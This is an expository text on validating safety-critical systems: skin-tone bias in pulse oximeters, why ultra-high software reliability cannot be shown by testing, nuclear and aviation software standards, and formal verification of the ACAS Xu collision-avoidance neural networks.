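Patients in intensive care often wear an oximeter while staff take regular samples of arterial blood, so hospital records contain the pairs of readings needed to check the device. Sjoding and colleagues used such records in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They paired readings taken within ten minutes of each other from patients receiving extra oxygen. The University of Michigan's records provided 10,789 pairs, and they repeated the analysis on records from several other hospitals. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia,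 in which the oximeter showed 92% to 96% but the blood sample showed less than 88%. The first two rows below show the results, as summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

| Patients | Missed low oxygen, Black patients | Missed low oxygen, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 12% | 4% |
| Several hospitals | 17% | 6% |
| Intensive care, Henry and colleagues | 6.2% | 3.6% |
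| Hospitalised children | 9.6% | 5.8% |

The third row uses results from 26,603 patients, tabulated in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. The fourth uses 9,023 pairs from 1,061 children, 183 of them Black, and comes from *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*. The difference is smaller in these two studies but is in the same direction.

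Bias is only part of the explanation. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found both a greater bias and a wider spread of errors in Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. A manufacturer could correct a bias by shifting the calibration curve, but that would not reduce the spread.

These studies have several weaknesses. They used race as a stand-in for skin tone, and saturation can change in the minutes between a reading and a blood sample. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that nearly all the earlier studies pooled readings from different makers' oximeters, so their results do not apply to any particular model.

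Sjoding and colleagues' rate is the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, so it also depends on how common low oxygen was among the patients. Suppose an oximeter misses one in five cases of low oxygen in every group and never gives a false warning. Where 5% of patients have low oxygen, about 1% of the reassuring readings are wrong. Where 10% do, about 2% are wrong, although the device works equally well in both groups. A threefold difference is hard to explain by how common low oxygen was alone, but the rates reflect both that and the device's error.

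There is less evidence about harm. The meta-analysis *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that low oxygen missed by the oximeter is probably more common in Black patients, and that patients with it have worse outcomes. It found too few comparable studies to conclude firmly whether the clinical effects differ between racial and ethnic groups.

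### Studies that measured skin tone

Prospective studies, in which researchers plan the measurements in advance, have given mixed results. According to the systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants, but only one participant had dark skin, so the study could not have found a difference.

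*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a retrospective study that graded skin colour on a scale, is harder to dismiss. It covered 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients and found no clinically significant association between skin colour and error. The average error for each grade was between about −0.4 and +0.5 points. But Martin and colleagues later found that a gap of that size can matter when many patients are close to a threshold.

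Researchers tested five fingertip oximeters from the English home-monitoring scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and true saturation values. They used a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light, to find each patient's individual typology angle (ITA). This angle is calculated from the lightness and yellowness of the skin, and is high for light skin and negative for dark skin. At the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) than for one with light skin (46°).

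The scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or less, the least sensitive oximeter gave readings above 94% in 27% of measurements on light-skinned patients and 62% on dark-skinned patients. Across the five models, the rate of these missed cases was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since the lowest rate for dark skin, 7.6%, was well below the highest rate for light skin.

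The root-mean-square error (Arms) showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. All five oximeters read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so the higher readings in dark-skinned patients increased the error at low saturations and reduced it at high ones. Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false warnings. A higher threshold for them would therefore catch more cases but also give more false warnings. It would probably not remove the whole difference, because the oximeters also tended to be worse at separating low from normal saturation in dark-skinned patients. All the patients were on ventilators, and poor circulation may have made the bias larger than it would be in home use.

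EquiOx was a study of 631 critically ill patients in San Francisco. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the oximeters often read too low, but that this bias was smaller on average in patients with darker skin. However, the dangerous errors, readings above the true value, were more frequent in those patients. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, so EquiOx provides less evidence about them than about the others.

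The most favourable result comes from a manufacturer, Masimo, which announced that a study of 50 intensive care patients found no occult hypoxaemia (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). Even if every patient counts as an independent trial, the zero-failure bound is 3/50, or 6%. That is too high to rule out the 4% rate that Sjoding and colleagues found in White patients, and the bound for dark-skinned patients alone would be higher.

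The error also affects diagnoses that depend on changes in saturation. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer of the breathing interruptions visible in airflow among Black participants than among white participants. If the scoring is based on a fall in the reading, an oximeter that always read two points too high would record the same fall as an accurate one. A weaker response to falling oxygen, as in the pigs, would make the fall look smaller. However, the two groups may also have differed in how far their oxygen actually fell.

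### An error without a broken part

The missed cases came from a systematic failure. The relation between R and saturation was different in people whose skin differed from that of the volunteers, so the reading could be wrong even when the diodes, the light sensor and the program all worked as designed. An FMEA of an oximeter would list a dead diode, a cracked lens or a broken wire, none of which caused the missed cases.

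Customer returns would not have exposed the error either, because a falsely normal reading gives neither the patient nor the nurse a reason to complain about the device. With almost no failures reported, Kimmerle and colleagues' correction would give an upper limit too high to be useful. Oximeters have been on sale since the 1980s, but even a long service record could not show whether their readings were accurate without blood samples for comparison.

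A bench test has a similar gap. Technicians can connect an oximeter to an electronic tester that imitates the signal from a finger, but the FDA considers such testers unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of SpO₂. A technician can check a pressure transmitter's accuracy by applying a known pressure, but checking an oximeter's requires a group of people with known saturations, including enough people with dark skin for a difference between skin tones to show. Researchers had reported overestimates in dark-skinned volunteers as early as 2005, fifteen years before Sjoding and colleagues' study.

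### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much larger laboratory study, with at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 pairs of readings. Investigators would compare each participant's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and measure the ITA there and where the sensor touches the skin. At least a quarter of participants would come from each of three ranges of the chart, and at least half of those in the darkest range would need an ITA of −50° or lower. Nobody who took part in fitting the calibration curve could be in the accuracy study. Developers of learned components follow the same rule when they keep test data separate from training data.

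The FDA would still require an Arms below 3%, but it added limits on differences in bias. The difference between any two of the three skin-tone groups, and across 100 degrees of ITA, would have to be less than 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85% and less than 1.5 points above 85%. Manufacturers would have to show this with statistical confidence, so a device with a true difference of exactly 1.5 points would usually fail.

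Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too loose because, in their study, differences of that size or less accompanied large differences in missed cases. The oximeter with the largest gap in their study, 1.5 points over 90 degrees, would probably fail the FDA's test, but those with smaller gaps might pass. By contrast, the trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA had raised its demands for clinical testing without sufficient rationale, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

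The proposed study would still use healthy volunteers. The lead investigator of EquiOx, quoted by the American College of Cardiology (2025), said that oximeters have "a lot more uncertainty" in critically ill patients than in the volunteers of validation studies. A more diverse group of volunteers would bring the test closer to the operational profile in skin tone, but not in illness or circulation. The guidance also would not cover oximeters for general wellness, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online, according to Healthcare Dive.

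The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made the final version a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, to be published if resources permit. The FDA's list of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), showed no final version as of 25 November. The FDA's 2013 guidance remains in place until the final version appears.

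## Flight-control software: why one failure in a billion hours cannot be tested

In a fly-by-wire airliner, a computer reads the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors many times a second and calculates how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most often quoted limit for civil airliners as one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this limit would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems. It is difficult to find out whether a program meets the limit before passengers depend on it.

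### Fixed faults and random inputs

A program can have a failure probability because the weather, the pilot and the sensors determine when an input that triggers a fault arrives. Some engineers object that a program is either correct or incorrect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), accepts that this is true of the program itself, whose faults are present from the start. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that the word "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, while the timing of failures remains uncertain.

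Suppose each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, and the program handles K inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

This is the same formula as for hardware with a constant failure rate, with λ = Kp. At ten inputs a second, a program handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion such flights, so p can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

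### Ten billion hours of testing

One failure in a billion ten-hour flights means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers can run several copies at once, which divides the waiting time by the number of copies. The middle column below gives Butler and Finelli's results, and the last column applies the same calculation to a ten times less strict limit of one failure per billion hours.

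| Copies on test | Years to first failure, one per billion ten-hour flights | Years to first failure, one per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140,000 | 114,000 |
| 10 | 114,000 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 10,000 | 114 | 11 |

Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. To support the target of one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, those copies would have to run without failure for about three times the average time to a first failure at that rate.

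Testing faster than real time works by skipping the waits between inputs, so it helps only if the system seldom has to act. A flight-control program has no such waits. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a program that takes a tenth of a second to process each input, with the same target of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods. The test takes 1.14 million years with ten inputs a second, 32 years with one input an hour, and 16 days with one a month.

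### Predicting reliability from debugging

When a program fails in testing, programmers usually find the fault, correct it and resume testing, so the time between failures tends to grow. Engineers fit a curve, called a reliability-growth model, to these times, or to the failure probability after each correction, to estimate how reliable the latest version is and how it will improve.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. In the program labelled A1, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these values implies that each correction divides the failure probability by about four. If the line continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The last of those bugs would cause a failure about once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, and at a tenth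 of a second per input, testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the line, which for A1 is based on six points, stays straight over another eleven orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing at much lower levels of reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364. It had increased less than fourfold while the testing time increased nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years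 of running.

A correction can also introduce a new fault. Growth models usually assume that corrections work, or average out the bad ones, but Littlewood argues that this is too optimistic for safety-critical software. A cautious tester treats the corrected program as new, counts only its failure-free operation since the last change, and so has to use the zero-failure bound again.

### Several versions of the same program

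A plant can install two or three pressure transmitters in case one fails. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one input a second, that gives a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if all three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, voting does not help, and the probability is 0.0036 per hour, over 300,000 times higher.

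Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

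Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes did not come from an unclear specification. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which should give the same result but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one small problem. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a program with several shared faults.

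Versions can fail together even when their authors have no misconception in common. Littlewood attributes this to variation in the difficulty of inputs. Suppose one input in a hundred is difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of the difficult inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict that two versions fail together on one in a million. The actual figure is

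0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. In general, the chance that both versions fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, where the difficulty of an input is the chance that a version fails on it.

Engineers can estimate the share of common failures in transmitters from thousands of maintenance records, but software has no comparable record. Butler and Finelli also show that tests cannot establish independence at the required level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If joint failures actually occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the voted system is about a thousand times worse, but a 100-year test would probably not produce a single joint failure.

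Extra versions still help. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's calculation, from Knight and Leveson's data, that voting among three versions reduces failures by a factor of five to nine on average. This is a worthwhile improvement, but far smaller than if the versions failed independently. Cost used to limit the method, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. If the same model writes every version, there is even less reason to assume independence.

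### Adding other kinds of evidence

In addition to test results, engineers have evidence from how a team worked, how its earlier products performed and whether anyone has proved parts of the program correct. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this evidence could add. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in.

With no prior belief, an engineer who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t₀. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. In one simple version of their model, prior trust counts as b hours of earlier failure-free running, and the median time to failure becomes

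b + t₀

An engineer who wants to conclude, after 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software's median time to failure is a billion hours must have believed before the test that it was already 999,990,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing to the engineer's confidence.

A development method's past successes cannot justify that much trust. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the engineer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the new program has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones and that someone has confirmed that all ten products were ultra-reliable.

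A proof that a program is correct can contain an error, and even a sound proof shows only that the program matches a formal description, which may misrepresent the aircraft or its surroundings. If the proof is wrong, the engineer knows nothing about how often the program will fail. Combining good tests, a good development process and past success justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the improvement is far too small to meet the strictest requirements.

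Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the conclusion still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the test equipment detected every failure then became more important. They regretted that the industry had not recorded how well its recommended practices worked, or how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

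They also said they would now put more emphasis on confidence. Good practice aims to remove faults, so it is evidence that a program may have none, but it gives little evidence of whether an imperfect program fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million. They rejected the idea that their 1993 paper had set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

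### Sizewell B

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when, for example, a pump fails or coolant escapes. It doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as flight-control software because it seldom has to act. If it has to act once a year and fails one time in 1,000, it will fail to shut the reactor down about once every 1,000 years, and a backup can reduce the risk further.

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a primary protection system that runs 100,000 lines of code. The government told the UK Parliament that this computerised system would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

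The designers originally required the primary system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The evidence included a review of the development process, extensive tests and an analysis of the code with a program called MALPAS. According to Littlewood, this was the largest analysis of its kind ever attempted, but MALPAS could not analyse some of the more complex code. The tests were not a statistically representative sample of real demands, so they could not support a failure probability. The experts agreed that the evidence justified a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this rate was low enough.

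Statistical testing followed, but accounts of its size differ. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes 5,000 simulated demands on the final version, to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand at 99% confidence. Littlewood's account implies about 46,000 demands, enough to support 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence, and places the test after licensing. Either number would be enough for the accepted figure, which requires 4,600 demands without a failure. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, 4,600 would take about a month. Testing one copy of flight-control software for long enough to support one failure per billion hours at 99% confidence would take about 525,000 years.

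Bishop and Povyakalo explain why a protection system suits this kind of test:

- Engineers can list the events that call for a shutdown, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate the resulting changes in temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux.
- Operators reset the system after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next.
- Every simulated event should lead to a shutdown, so a failure is easy to recognise.

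A test oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. EDF Energy (2024), which operates the Sizewell B nuclear plant, lists an oracle, an operational profile and independent tests as the elements of statistical testing. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a study in which researchers took the test conditions for a digital system from a reactor's risk assessment.

Testers may not have the whole system available at once. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in England, they could test only one component of the protection system. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore worked out a bound from separate tests of the components. If a system fails only when two different programs both fail, the worst case is that they fail on exactly the same inputs. A test of either program could then reveal the problem, so 2,300 failure-free tests of each count as 4,600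 for the system, without assuming that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood proposed another way to use a simple backup. Engineers may be able to argue that a simple device has no design faults at all, which nobody could credibly claim for 100,000 lines of code. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any design fault, then

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

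bounds the probability that both fail through design faults. This requires the main system's failure to be independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is more plausible than two complex programs failing independently. At Sizewell B, the calculation could apply only to the events that the secondary system covers.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still limits the reliability a plant may claim for software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. ONR expects evidence of high-quality development and a separate examination by people independent of the supplier. It highly recommends statistical testing, but as support for other analysis. Nuclear regulators from several countries take a similar view in the Regulator Task Force on Safety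 Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They hold that testing the finished code is not enough for a safety assessment, and they consider their positions applicable to machine learning as well.

### What DO-178C requires

Aviation authorities accept software based on how developers produced and checked it. The main guidance, DO-178C, published in 2011, sorts software into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more checks, and someone other than the author must do more of them. At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

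DO-178C warns, in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, that meeting the requirements of a level does not give a program a failure rate. It also concluded that the available methods of predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. The limit of one failure in a billion hours that Littlewood and Strigini quote also formally excludes software faults.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this approach amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting a weaker method because nobody can demonstrate that probability. Daniels and Tudor reply by citing the service record of software developed under DO-178B, the previous edition, in force from 1992. About 27,000 commercial jets were flying in 2021, and no investigation had attributed the loss of a jet in passenger service to such software departing from its requirements.

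If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size accumulates a billion hours in about twelve years. By the zero-failure bound, a billion hours without such a loss support a rate of at most three per billion hours. But the figure pools many different programs, counts only destroyed aircraft, and became available only after decades of passenger flights. Applying it to a new program requires assuming that the new program resembles the old ones.

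The record also leaves out mistakes in the requirements. Daniels and Tudor note that the software met its requirements in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Those requirements caused it to push the nose down after a sensor failed. DO-178C's checks may be very good at making a program match its requirements, but safety also depends on the requirements being right. Daniels and Tudor consider requirements the weak link and recommend writing them in formal languages so that software can check them for gaps and contradictions.

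### "Proven in use" for software

IEC 61508 also recommends particular development methods for each safety integrity level. An annex adds a statistical option for existing software with a record of use. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which gives the following amounts of failure-free experience at 95% confidence:

| Safety integrity level | Demands without failure | Hours without failure |
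|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These are the zero-failure bounds for the strict end of each band. The demands apply to protective functions and the hours to continuous ones.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* against comparing a service record directly with such a table. They imagine a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. The zero-failure bound gives a rate of at most three failures per 100 million hours, which is within the SIL 3 band. But the calculation holds only if the new use has the same distribution of inputs as the old one and the logs record every failure.

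One example is a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The previous users never entered that combination, so it does not appear in the logs. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 hours at the new site, the program fails there over 3,000 times as often as the bound allows. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

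Operating systems cause a further problem because they retain state from earlier inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown, including its timing, as a single input, and such a sequence is unlikely ever to recur. They also require exactly the same inputs to occur in the future, which seems too strict, because a random sample supports conclusions about inputs outside it if future inputs come from the same distribution. But one customer's logs are not a random sample of another customer's use. Programs that restart from the same state after every demand, as many protection systems do, are much easier to assess.

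Daniels and Tudor go further and call the usual statistical model of software failures fundamentally flawed. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on its first leap day. Running thousands of copies at once would not reveal the fault sooner, because they would all have the same date. A test can easily miss a condition that its designers did not consider. Ladkin and Littlewood would also reject a reliability figure based on those hours, since the logged period did not represent future use. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistical model may suit some simple programs that keep no memory of earlier inputs.

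### Where a number is possible and useful

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that leaving software without a figure can itself lead to poor decisions. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts often assign the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹. Failures of A and B together then appear negligible, so engineers try to improve C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the combined rate for A and B is

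10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

which is ten times C's. The engineers should work on the program or its backup first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to show this.

For some programs, testers can try every possible input, so they need neither an operational profile nor a confidence level. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm at 320 cases per second on each processor core, including the time to check every answer. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At that speed per core, a 32-core computer would test them all in under four hours. If a monitoring program has too many possible inputs to test them all, testers may still be able to try every input that requires it to act.

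Checking the answers took most of the time. Without the check, each core could run about a million cases per second. At that speed, a single core would take about three and a half years to run the 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs that Butler and Finelli needed to find A1's last bug. With the check, it would take more than 10,000 years. Both figures assume that a flight-control program would run as fast as Ashmore's algorithm and that its inputs could be tested separately.

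Ashmore does not expect standards to require such figures, because many programs are unsuitable. For real-time software, supporting a claim of even one failure per million hours with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore regards as barely plausible. Testing every possible input also becomes impossible as inputs grow. Even a ten-by-ten greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values.

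## A collision-avoidance network with five inputs: what can be proved

A computer can sometimes prove that a statement about a small neural network holds for every input, even when the inputs are real numbers and testers cannot try them all because there are infinitely many. A standard test case for such proofs is a set of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn and how sharply.

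### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated which advisory best balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and stored a score for each advisory in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

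Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The engineers chose nine values for the time, and there are five possible previous advisories, so there are 45 combinations, each with its own network. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

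The table comes close to a complete specification for the network, whereas nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. An engineer can look up the right scores for any situation in the table and compare them with the network's. Because the inputs are physical quantities, people can also write rules, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching.

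*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them had ended in failure, the zero-failure bound would be two failures per million encounters of the simulated kind. But a simulation can easily miss a small region of inputs where a network always gives the wrong advisory.

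Engineers may not need a learned component. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a branching structure of yes-or-no decisions. Such a structure can reproduce a table exactly, so there would be no approximation to verify.

### Proof by cases

To verify a network formally, an engineer states a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet there. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the region.

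The search is possible because each hidden unit has only two cases. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is active) or zero if it is not (inactive). Once the verifier has assumed a case for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard algorithms can solve.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

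h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. There are four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 2 | x | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case gives an output above 2, so the property holds. A different property, that the output always equals the input, fails. In the second row the output is −x, so x = −1 gives y = 1, a counterexample. Katz and colleagues describe the network as always returning its input, but their equations make this true only when x is zero or more. The slip does not affect their worked example, where x is between 0 and 1, but it shows that people can misread even two units.

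With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. In the small network, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one unit is inactive in each half, and y is at most 1 in one half and 2 in the other. Modern verifiers repeat the bounding and splitting until they have settled every part of the region.

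### Ten properties in 2017

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

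They then tested ten properties. The times below are the computing times for the questions that Reluplex finished.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
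| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
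| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The total is about ten days. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the error was in the property. The violation of property 8 was a real error in the network, which disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

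They also tested robustness, which means that the advisory stays the same when the inputs change by at most a small amount δ. Testing this does not require a rule about which advisory is right. Of five arbitrary points, three were robust at the largest δ tested, 0.1, while the other two had counterexamples at 0.05. The slowest of these proofs took about four hours.

### The verification competition

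Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams and 25 sets of problems were in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

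The ACAS Xu set contains 186 questions, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. In 2026 three verifiers answered all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. For property 1, the verifier PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it finished. The 2026 results also resolve the cases Reluplex left open. Property 1 holds on the remaining four networks, and the totals imply that property 7 is false. A proof applies only to the weights it was made for, so engineers have to repeat the checks after retraining, but they can now run the whole set in minutes.

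Verifiers can also handle some much larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It answered 38 of 60 questions about six smaller image classifiers, where the organisers had included questions it had already failed to answer in longer runs. The difficulty depends on the size of the input region and how developers trained the network, as well as on the number of parameters.

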